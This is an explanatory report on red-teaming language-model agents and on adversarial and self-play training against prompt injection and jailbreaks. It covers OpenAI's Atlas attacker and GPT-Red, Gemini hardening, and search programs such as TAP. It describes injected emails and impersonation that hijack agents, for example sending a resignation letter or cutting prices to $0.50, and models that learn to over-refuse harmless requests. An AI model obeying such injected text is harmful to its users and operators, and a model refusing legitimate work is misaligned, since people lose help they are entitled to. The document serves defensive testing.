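| Gradient methods | Parameters, or a good substitute model | Computing, which grows with the model | Sensitivity to changes that people overlook |
| Reinforcement learning | Many runs of the system | Training a capable attacker and building a simulator | Long sequences of harmful actions |

These are tendencies, since nobody has compared all four methods on the same system with the same budget. A team that can afford two should probably choose two with different weaknesses, such as human testers and a search program that generates variations of the attacks they find.

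### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the Atlas browser's agent. This attacker proposes an injection, such as text to hide in an email, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before committing to a final attack.

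The record is much more useful than a verdict of "failed". It could show that the agent never opened the email, or that it started on the harmful task and then became suspicious, which would require different revisions. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones. This advantage helps find weaknesses early, but a success rate measured this way would describe an unusually well-informed attacker.

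OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because serious attacks, such as sending money from a victim's bank account, take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether they worked. OpenAI says that most earlier automated attackers found simple failures, such as making an agent produce a particular phrase or misuse a single tool. Its own attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

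In the published example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its hidden instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that the program adds something to human testing, but weaker evidence that it could replace people, because OpenAI doesn't say how large the human campaign was or whether people found strategies that the program missed. (OpenAI did compare a later attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers.) The post gives no overall success rates from before or after the repairs, so it shows that the method finds real weaknesses but not how many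 remain.

### Making the copy realistic

An attack on a copy is informative only to the extent that the copy behaves like the real system. For the competition's coding scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used real open-source projects and conversations from real coding sessions. In some other scenarios, a language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. This is easier than connecting real tools, but simulated responses may lack the errors and odd formatting that an agent encounters in use.

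Simulators also contain ordinary bugs. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested Fides. NIST's staff spent several days improving it and fixed various bugs in its attack scenarios. They also added three attacks it had left out: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing user data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the malicious instructions in all three cases, which the original version could not have revealed.

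A simulation can also be too pessimistic. Biggio and colleagues tested a login system that combined a face match with a fingerprint match. At a typical setting, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors in an ordinary test. They then simulated a perfect fake face or fingerprint by replacing the impostor's score for that match with one from the genuine user. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a fake face and 70% with a fake fingerprint. This refuted the common belief that an attacker would have to fake both, at least for perfect fakes. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that fakes are usually worse in practice, so the 70% figure is not a forecast.

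### Scoring the attacks

A program can easily check some outcomes. If the goal is to send a file to a certain address, it can search the record of the agent's actions for that email. Other outcomes require judgement, such as whether a reply hides what happened. The competition used a program to check the actions and a language model to judge the replies. The model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and an attack succeeded only if every score was above 7. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

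Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish what the tester means by success from what the automatic scorer counts as success. Small errors in the scorer matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. The scorer counts 9 of them but also wrongly counts 2% of the 990 failures, or about 20. It reports about 29 successes, almost three times the true number, and about two-thirds are false. Testers can remove the false successes by checking every reported success. They should also check a sample of the reported failures, since a scorer that misses real successes makes the system look safer than it is.

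Success rates also depend on what is counted. Contestants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for scoring. Their successes amount to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that published success rates often differ in such ways, so comparing them may be of little use in judging which system is safer.

### Plotting performance against attack strength

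A single success rate describes an attack at only one strength. Biggio and colleagues repeat the test with increasingly powerful attackers and plot the system's performance at each strength. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve.

Suppose two word-weight spam filters both have a threshold of 5, and a spam email contains four telltale words. Filter A gives them weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1, while filter B gives each a weight of 2.5. The spammer knows the weights and misspells the heaviest words first.

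| Words misspelled | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, blocked | 10, blocked |
| 1 | 4, gets through | 7.5, blocked |
| 2 | 2, gets through | 5, blocked |
| 3 | 1, gets through | 2.5, gets through |

An ordinary test covers only the top row, where the filters look equally good. Repeating the exercise on thousands of emails and plotting the share blocked in each row would give a curve for each filter, and filter A's would fall sooner.

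Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on eight real spam filters, which used two learning methods and between 1,000 and 20,000 words. They trained each filter on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000. The eight performed almost equally on unaltered email. As the number of words the spammer could change per email increased, the filters got worse at very different rates, and each failed completely somewhere between 30 and 50 words. One filter that used 20,000 words clearly did best throughout, though it had not stood out on unaltered email.

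Curves can also cross. The same researchers compared two settings of a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest, in a test where an attacker could poison the training data. One setting was slightly better with clean data but fell behind when about 1% of the data came from the attacker. The other hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30%. The right choice therefore depends on how much data an attacker could plausibly insert, which should already be in the threat model.

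Each point on the curve should come from the most damaging attack allowed at that strength. Biggio and Roli criticise the habit of testing with the smallest change that fools a model. That measures how sensitive the model is, but a spammer who can change 50 words has no reason to stop at the first version that barely gets through.

The same attack on a language-model agent may fail once and work the next time, so an attack's strength can mean the number of tries. NIST tried attacks with five different harmful goals and found an average success rate of 57% on one try and 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, nearly all would have succeeded within 25, so the remaining failures suggest that some cases were much harder than others.

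### What 300 failures show

Suppose the shop runs 300 simulated attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, each attack would have a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that all 300 failed would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. Higher success rates would make a clean result even less likely. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of attacks, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

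An attack success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. Attacks on the most robust model in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. If each independent attack had that chance of success, a test of 300 attacks would record no successes about 22% of the time, while an attacker who sent 10,000 emails could expect about 50 successes.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the shop's 300 attacks are ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the versions of an idea tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten attacks than 300. Ten failed attacks show only that the success rate is below about 26%. Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the scorer recognises only 80% of real successes, the upper limit for 300 independent attacks rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

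Above all, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate for a particular threat model, which includes how often each kind of attack occurs. A new kind of attack can have a very different rate. NIST tested an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks specifically for that model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed, and running more tests with the old attacks would not have revealed the higher rate. Researchers have found the same problem when adapting attacks to published defences.

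### Ranking and repairing the weaknesses

A rare attack can be more urgent to fix than a common one. If 40% of attacks on the shop's agent obtain a false refund of $20 and 2% reveal a customer's address, the shop should fix the address lookup first, because it can't make a leaked address private again.

NIST's average of 57% similarly combined harmless and disastrous outcomes, from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was serious and often succeeded, so it is an obvious priority. Stealing files succeeded less often, but NIST warns against ignoring it for that reason.

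The record of a successful attack can help developers decide where to fix the system. OpenAI used its attacker's findings to train a new version of the browser agent and to improve monitoring, the safety instructions given to the model and the safeguards around it.

After a repair, the shop should rerun the attacks that worked before, along with ordinary customer requests to check that the agent is still useful. It also needs to try new attacks aimed at the repaired system. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, though they note that this is difficult and slow, and that researchers often do it poorly. The shop could use testers who did not design the repair, and hide some of their attacks from the engineers so that nobody can tune the agent to pass the test.

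## Training a model on attacks generated in advance

Developers can also use successful simulated attacks for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks together with the correct responses to them. Retraining a spam filter on last week's spam is the reactive version. In the anticipatory version, the defender generates the attacks.

### The min-max formula

Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep a model's errors small on the examples as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead tried to keep errors small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. They wrote this goal as a formula:

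min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct one.
- E is the average over all the pairs of x and y that the model would ordinarily meet.

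The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change that maximizes the loss. The developer then picks the parameters that minimize the average of these maximum losses.

In the earlier comparison of two spam filters, filter A relied mainly on one heavily weighted word and filter B weighted four words equally. Suppose the loss is 1 if the spam gets through and 0 if the filter blocks it, and S contains every way of misspelling a single word. Both filters have a loss of 0 on the unaltered email, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. But misspelling filter A's heaviest word lowers its total to 4, below the threshold of 5, so its worst loss is 1. Filter B's total never falls below 7.5, so its worst loss is 0 and it does better under the formula.

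S is the set of changes that the threat model allows the attacker to make. If the worst loss is close to zero on every example, none of these changes can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed slightly larger changes.

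For a language model, δ is better thought of as a passage of inserted text, because an attacker can't add a small number to a word. S might then be all the text that fits in one email, which is too much to search completely. Developers have to train on the attacks their search programs find and hope the model also learns to resist the rest.

### A stock of attacks, or new ones at every step

A developer can generate attacks beforehand and mix them into the training data. This takes fairly little compute, but the attacks don't change as the model learns, so they may target weaknesses it no longer has. Alternatively, the developer can recompute the attacks against the current model at every training step.

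Mądry and colleagues recomputed their attacks for each batch of small colour photographs. They followed the gradient for seven steps to find changes that raised the loss, keeping every colour value within 8 of the original (on a scale from 0 to 255), then updated the network on the altered photographs with the correct labels. Each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The finished network classified 45.8% of photographs correctly under their hardest attack, a result they called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

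Recomputing helps only if the attacks are strong. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested a photograph classifier that Kurakin had earlier helped to train on recomputed attacks that took only one gradient step. Such attacks made it err on 26.6% of photographs, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary classifier. When they made a small random change to each photograph before taking the gradient step, the error rates rose to 64.8% and 80.0%, so the improvement over the ordinary classifier fell from 43 percentage points to 15. The classifier had mostly learned to make its gradient misleading close to each photograph, which weakened the attack used in training but did not make the classifier much harder to fool.

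A model can't interfere with the computation of attacks on a different model. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained a classifier alternately on attacks against itself and attacks against other, fixed classifiers. They tested it with attacks computed on classifiers that weren't used in training. The error rate under the most effective of these attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The new classifier was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew its parameters and took several gradient steps.

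Training on a fixed stock of attacks can therefore be a reasonable defence against attackers who have to reuse attacks from elsewhere. It is less convincing when attackers can search for new attacks on the deployed model itself, as they can with any public chatbot. However, finding one good prompt injection may take many queries, so repeating the search at every training step of a large language model can take a lot of compute.

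### Attacking Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the most detailed attempts to train a widely used language model this way. Gemini, Google's family of language models, can read a user's emails and calendar and act through other software.

The threat model concerns theft of private information. In a typical test, an invented user mentions something sensitive, such as a passport number, in a conversation with Gemini and later asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attacker controls only the text of that email and wants Gemini to send the sensitive information to an address the attacker has chosen. The attack fails if Gemini only summarises the email.

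The researchers used three programs to search for injections:

- **Actor Critic** has a language model write an injection, observes how probable the harmful action becomes, and has the language model revise the injection to raise that probability.
- **Beam Search** starts with a plain request for the information, adds random fragments of text to the end, and keeps the fragments that make the harmful action more probable.
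- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** has a language model write several versions of an injection, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones further. It sees only the text Gemini produces, without any probabilities.

TAP is the most worrying of these in practice because it needs only a chatbot's replies, and outsiders usually can't see the internal probabilities. Finding a successful injection against undefended Gemini 2.0 with these searches cost less than $10, so the price would hardly deter an attacker.

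Google DeepMind first tried defences that leave the model unchanged. These included spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own behaviour. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that the better ones worked well against basic attacks but much less well once the attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind then turned to adversarial training on generated injections, which it calls model hardening. Adaptive attackers have since defeated several trained defences too.

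### The recipe for the training data

The researchers built the training data in three steps.

1. They generated varied, realistic conversations in which a user asks Gemini to do something that involves reading outside data.
2. They ran the automated attacks on these conversations and put the injections that succeeded into the outside data.
3. They generated correct responses, which carry out the user's request and ignore the injection, and filtered out the faulty ones.

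They then fine-tuned Gemini on the result, meaning that they trained the finished model further on these new examples.

Each step guards against a different failure. If the conversations are too alike, the model may learn to be careful only in that one situation. It would learn little from injections that already fail. Filtering is needed because a response might leak the passport number or refuse to summarise the email at all. A model trained on many refusals would score well on a test that only counted leaks, but users would soon stop asking it about their email because it would refuse too often.

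### What the training achieved

After training, the researchers reran their search programs against the hardened model. They tested it on email, which had been in the training data, and on a calendar tool, which they had deliberately left out. The table shows the share of test conversations in which TAP's injection succeeded.

| Tool | Used in training? | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
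| Email | Yes | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 points |
| Calendar | No | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 points |

Across all three attacks and both tools, the success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points. For example, a fall of 47 points from 60% would leave 13%, while a 47% reduction would leave about 32%.

The average also makes the defence look more effective than it would be in use. The four results for Actor Critic and Beam Search fell by about 58 points on average, much more than the two for TAP. But attackers can choose their method, and one who knew to use TAP, the better search, against the calendar, the weaker tool, would still succeed about 19 times in 20. The training therefore did very little to protect the calendar from the attacker who matters most.

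The email result is a real improvement because the attacks were aimed at the hardened model. But the defence still failed in half of the cases, which is far too often for a company to rely on it alone, especially if the assistant can send money or private files.

The researchers also tried existing attacks on the hardened model without revising them. On 1,799 prompts, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, a drop of 74 points, compared with an average of 47 for the revised attacks. The existing attacks were a static test set that exploited weaknesses the model had before the training, and no search program had looked for the weaknesses that remained. Any substantial change to a model would probably break some attacks that had worked 92% of the time, even if the new version were no safer overall. The 18% is a fair estimate of the success rate if attackers kept using their old injections, but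 attackers who can find a new one for a few dollars have little reason to do that.

### Making artificial attacks teach a general lesson

The developer wants the model to learn that text from outsiders has no authority to change the user's task. Training rewards anything that produces the correct responses, however, and there are often easier ways to produce them. If every injection in the training data asks for a passport number, the model can succeed by becoming wary of passport numbers. It may then obey an email that tells it to cancel tomorrow's meetings. If all the injections arrive by email, it may learn to distrust email but still trust calendar entries, which would explain the calendar result. (It might also be that TAP is simply very good at finding openings in an unfamiliar tool.)

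The obvious remedy is to vary the attacks. For the shop's customer-service agent, they should arrive through emails, attachments and notes in the order database, appear in both long and short conversations, and target refunds and addresses or try to waste time. Variety is hard to judge by looking at the data, though, because a developer may vary everything except the one feature the model relies on. A better check is to leave one kind of attack out of training and test the model on it.

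The weakest version of this check withholds only particular wordings from training. *TRACER* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting prompt injection, tested its model on new templates and paraphrases from the same general families of attack used in training. The model's improvement carried over to these, so it had not merely memorised strings of text. The paper states that this result covers known attacks and close relatives, and does not show robustness to arbitrary ones. It also recommends combining the method with safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

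Leaving out whole strategies is a harder test. *ToolHazard* (2026) describes a program that builds artificial environments for agents and finds places in them to hide injections. Its developers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on three attack strategies and tested it on three others. The success rate of the unfamiliar strategies fell from 37.19% to 26.92%. When they trained the model on all six, the rate was only slightly lower, at 25.45%. The model had apparently learned most of what it could about the second three strategies from the first three. But about one attack in four still worked even when the training had included its strategy, and it isn't clear that more variety would have fixed that. The developers have not yet tested the model on naturally occurring attacks.

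*SecPO* (2026) tests its model on attack methods and types of task that were not used in training. The training data were general instruction-following examples, with injections found by PAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly revises an attack on another. The tests generated attacks in three other ways: a genetic search, TAP and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They also included science questions, mathematics problems and agents that use tools. This is a sensible design, since real attackers won't restrict themselves to the defender's search program. However, TAP works much like PAIR with branching added, so resisting it is weaker evidence of robustness to new attacks than resisting the attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

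For a company with its own agent, leaving a tool out of the training is probably the most useful of these checks. Companies keep connecting their agents to new software, and the calendar result suggests that a defence may not work there. The shop could leave its order notes out of the training, then attack the agent through them. If the agent does badly, the shop should add order notes to the training data and leave out something else for the next test. It should also assume that any tool it connects later is unprotected until it has been tested.

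The training data also needs harmless cases that look suspicious. The shop's agent exists to act on requests in customers' emails, so it can't treat every instruction from an outsider as an attack. It should consider an email that says "please refund order 1182, it arrived broken", but refuse one that asks for somebody else's address. Both emails may be equally polite and urgent, so the agent has to judge whether the sender is entitled to what they ask for. If the training data contains only requests that should be refused, the agent may learn to ignore anything phrased as a request.

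A good look-alike differs from a real attack only in the feature that makes it an attack. For instance, the shop could pair a successful injection that asks for an address with a nearly identical email in which a customer asks what address the shop has on file for her own order. An email from a worried customer quoting a scam message she received would also be useful, because the agent should read the quoted instructions and answer her question without obeying them.

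### The cost in ordinary ability

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, so developers have good reason to fear that it will make other models worse at their normal work. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. The task was harder because the network had to give the right answer for a whole region around each photograph, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. The effect was worst in small networks. When the researchers trained a very small digit classifier against strong attacks, it assigned every image to the same class, though it could learn the digits well from ordinary training.

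Training on Tramèr and colleagues' mixture of borrowed and recomputed attacks reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs much less. The error rate rose from 22.0% to between 23.6% and 24.2% for one classifier, and from 19.6% to 20.2% for a larger one. But the protection was also weaker, because the classifiers remained vulnerable to attackers with full access.

The evidence from Gemini is more encouraging, since Google DeepMind says that hardening the model didn't significantly affect its performance on normal tasks. This is plausible, because ignoring a hidden instruction doesn't obviously conflict with writing a good summary. An image classifier has to lose some accuracy to become less sensitive to its input, but a language model may only need to treat the user's words differently from everyone else's.

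Still, a test of normal tasks can miss the damage this training is most likely to do. Suppose the shop gives its hardened agent 1,000 ordinary requests, of which 20 depend on following a legitimate instruction inside a document, such as a supplier's note on how to process a return. If the agent now ignores all 20 instructions, its score falls by at most 2 percentage points, which the shop might dismiss as noise. The shop should score those 20 requests separately and compare the results from before and after training, because some may have failed before training too.

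### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5, the hardened generation, its most secure model family to date, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the 2026 public competition, where 8.5% of attempts against it succeeded. This result doesn't contradict the claim, since a model can be more secure than its predecessors and still less secure than its competitors. The competition didn't measure how much the hardening helped, because it didn't include an unhardened copy of the same model. The 8.5% can't be compared with the 53.6% from the email test, because it counts every attempt, including weak ones, while the email figure is the success rate of an injection selected through a long search.

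Greater capability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training method influenced its robustness more than its general capability did. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models on long agent tasks, also found that capability alone does not make a model robust, as Google DeepMind had seen in its own models a year earlier. A more capable model follows instructions more skilfully, including an attacker's instructions if it mistakes them for the user's.

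Developers therefore have to repeat the attacks and training for each new model, and make sure the new training doesn't erase older defences. Some now train the attacker alongside the defender so that the attacks keep up with the defences. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once and then ignored.

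There is little public evidence on prompt injection against Gemini 4, the current generation. The section on adversarial robustness in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks in which the user is the attacker and seeks help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's test of agents on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful injections against another version, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, says it knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on that model. If it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually hard to attack.

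## Training attacker and defender models together

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it. In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so the attacks change as the defence does. When the defender learns to resist a trick, the attacker stops being rewarded for it and has to find another. Together, the two models approximate the min-max formula, with the attacker doing the maximizing and the defender the minimizing.

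*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training on fixed attacks, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Training on fixed attacks soon gave near-perfect scores on those attacks. But on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, 74.2% of attacks succeeded before any extra training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. The two methods did about equally well on a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, where 10.4% and 10.6% of attacks succeeded.

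### One training round

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the self-play algorithm behind an attacker built at OpenAI. With the shop's agent as the defender, one round would go like this:

1. **Scenario.** A customer asks where her order is, and the agent has to read the order notes to answer. The training program chooses the notes as the place for the attack and gives the attacker a goal, such as a false refund.
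2. **Attack.** The attacker sees the customer's question and the original notes, then writes text to insert. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits one. Only the submitted attack counts.
3. **Validity check.** The program rejects any attack that breaks the threat model, for example by altering text outside the notes. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. **Defender's action.** The defender reads the altered notes and carries on. It might issue the refund, refuse to continue, or ignore the injection and answer the customer.
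5. **Scoring.** Ordinary software checks whether a refund went out, and a language model judges whether the customer got a correct answer.
6. **Rewards.** The attacker earns 1 if the refund went out. The defender earns 1 if it did not and the customer got her answer. All other outcomes earn 0.
7. **Updates.** The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts each model's parameters to make whatever earned it a reward more likely.

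These rewards do not always add up to 1. If the defender refuses to continue, neither model receives a reward. This seems sensible for prompt injection, since an attacker rewarded for every defender failure could earn that reward just by making the notes unreadable.

### Why the defender must finish its task

The table compares two ways of rewarding the shop's agent when the notes contain an injection.

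| What the agent does | Reward for resisting only | Reward for resisting and finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the injection | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses to continue | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the injection and answers the customer | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent falls for 30% of injections when it tries to help and otherwise answers correctly. If the reward depends only on resisting injections, trying to help earns 0.7 on average and refusing earns 1, so training pushes the agent to refuse everything. If the reward also requires finishing the task, trying to help still earns 0.7 on average, but refusing earns 0.

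The drawback of the second scheme is that it treats a refusal as no better than a false refund. The shop could instead give a safe refusal an intermediate reward. If that reward is 0.3, refusing has a higher expected reward than attempting the task only when the agent would fall for the injection more than 70% of the time. At 0.9, that threshold drops to 10%, which might suit a task where a mistake could reveal someone's address.

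Over-refusal can be extreme. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a defence that does not use self-play, on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The defence stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the model's answer rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Refusing is often the correct response to a jailbreak, so the training also needs harmless requests that the defender should answer. Liu and colleagues' attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, and can win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless one.

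### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for its Atlas browser. GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, attacks many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues made most of its training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. They pause the defender where it reads outside material and let the attacker change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In some tasks, the attack is an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a doctored receipt.

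The attacker usually has access to the user's latest message and the material it will alter, and sometimes to the defender's full record of reasoning and actions. It can query the defender a limited number of times, but it can't alter privileged files, such as the user's instructions to the agent.

Other environments cover what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, which are closer to jailbreaks. In these, an attacker tries to override higher-priority instructions, as when a user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a PIN that its developer told it never to reveal. Some environments cover jailbreaks meant to elicit harmful content, but GPT-Red had less training on these, on images and on multi-turn attacks.

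Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then used a population of defenders with different strengths, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

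GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest published safety training run. OpenAI doesn't give the amount in dollars or chip-hours.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues measured how much self-play contributes to the defence. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust against attacks left out of training.

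### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the GPT-Red attacker model with human testers on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Self-play accounts for only part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-Red could do this too, in addition to having its training. The researchers also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* adds that human testers keep finding things GPT-Red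 misses.

In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, a live agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red first received a description of Vendy and practised on a close simulation. By posing as a trusted administrator, it then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack transferred from simulation to a working business, but this was only one agent, and most outsiders wouldn't have such a good simulation to practise on.

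### How GPT-Red's attacks trained GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, then its newest model. The released model therefore learned from an attacker that was no longer being trained, as in Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, although GPT-Red was a much stronger attacker. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train several of GPT-5.6's predecessors.

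The best-known result concerns "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the notes a model writes while reasoning so that it treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks. They succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran several other tests, which differ in how unfamiliar the attacks were.

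| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Attackers trained by self-play | Probably the individual attacks, but not the method | Under 10% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | The environments | 0.05% |
| Repeat of the competition | GPT-Red | The scenarios | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections left out of training | GPT-Red | The strongest attacks, some datasets and all programming tasks | From 11% to almost 50% |
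| Attacks from the original competition | People | The attacks and their authors | None |

The 0.05% figure means one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. That low rate is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on this attacker's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed much more often.

In a fourth, more demanding test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each type of task, and all programming tasks, out of training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors. According to The Next Web, over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5, compared with fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

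Only the last test used attacks written by people, and those came from a fixed set written for earlier models. Tests by outsiders who can adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 are better evidence of how well it resists human attackers.

OpenAI also tested whether the model had become safer only because it refused more requests. It reports that normal abilities were unaffected and that the model did not refuse legitimate requests by default.

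### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, designed by Liu and colleagues, trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers it, and the guard classifier WildGuard labels the result. Each role can reason privately before it writes. Training compares each role's rewards only with other rewards for that role, which Liu and colleagues found important when one model learns two opposite jobs.

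Self-RedTeam uses far less compute than GPT-Red. A typical experiment took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. It also reduced the success of attacks that search for weaknesses in the trained model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises an attack, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

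Liu and colleagues also prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. In this game, an unsafe answer earns the defender -1, while a safe one, even a refusal, earns 0 or more.

Suppose some prompt still produced an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could always send that prompt, so its equilibrium strategy must give the defender a payoff of -1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

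The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice. "Safe" means whatever the scorer counts as safe. The proof also relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, so it gives little assurance that the defender will be useful. The actual training includes extra rewards that are not part of the theorem's game, such as rewards for following the right format.

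### Separate attackers and defenders

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that a single model receives conflicting updates when it learns both to attack and to defend. They instead train separate attacker and defender models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. They first teach the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks.

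Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Suppose a defender gives a helpful answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and an unsafe answer worth -1 the tenth time. A guarantee about averages would permit this, because the defender's average of 0.8 is better than the 0 it would get for refusing. Under the stricter definition, the defender would never choose the unsafe answer, because refusing would earn more. This guarantee also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

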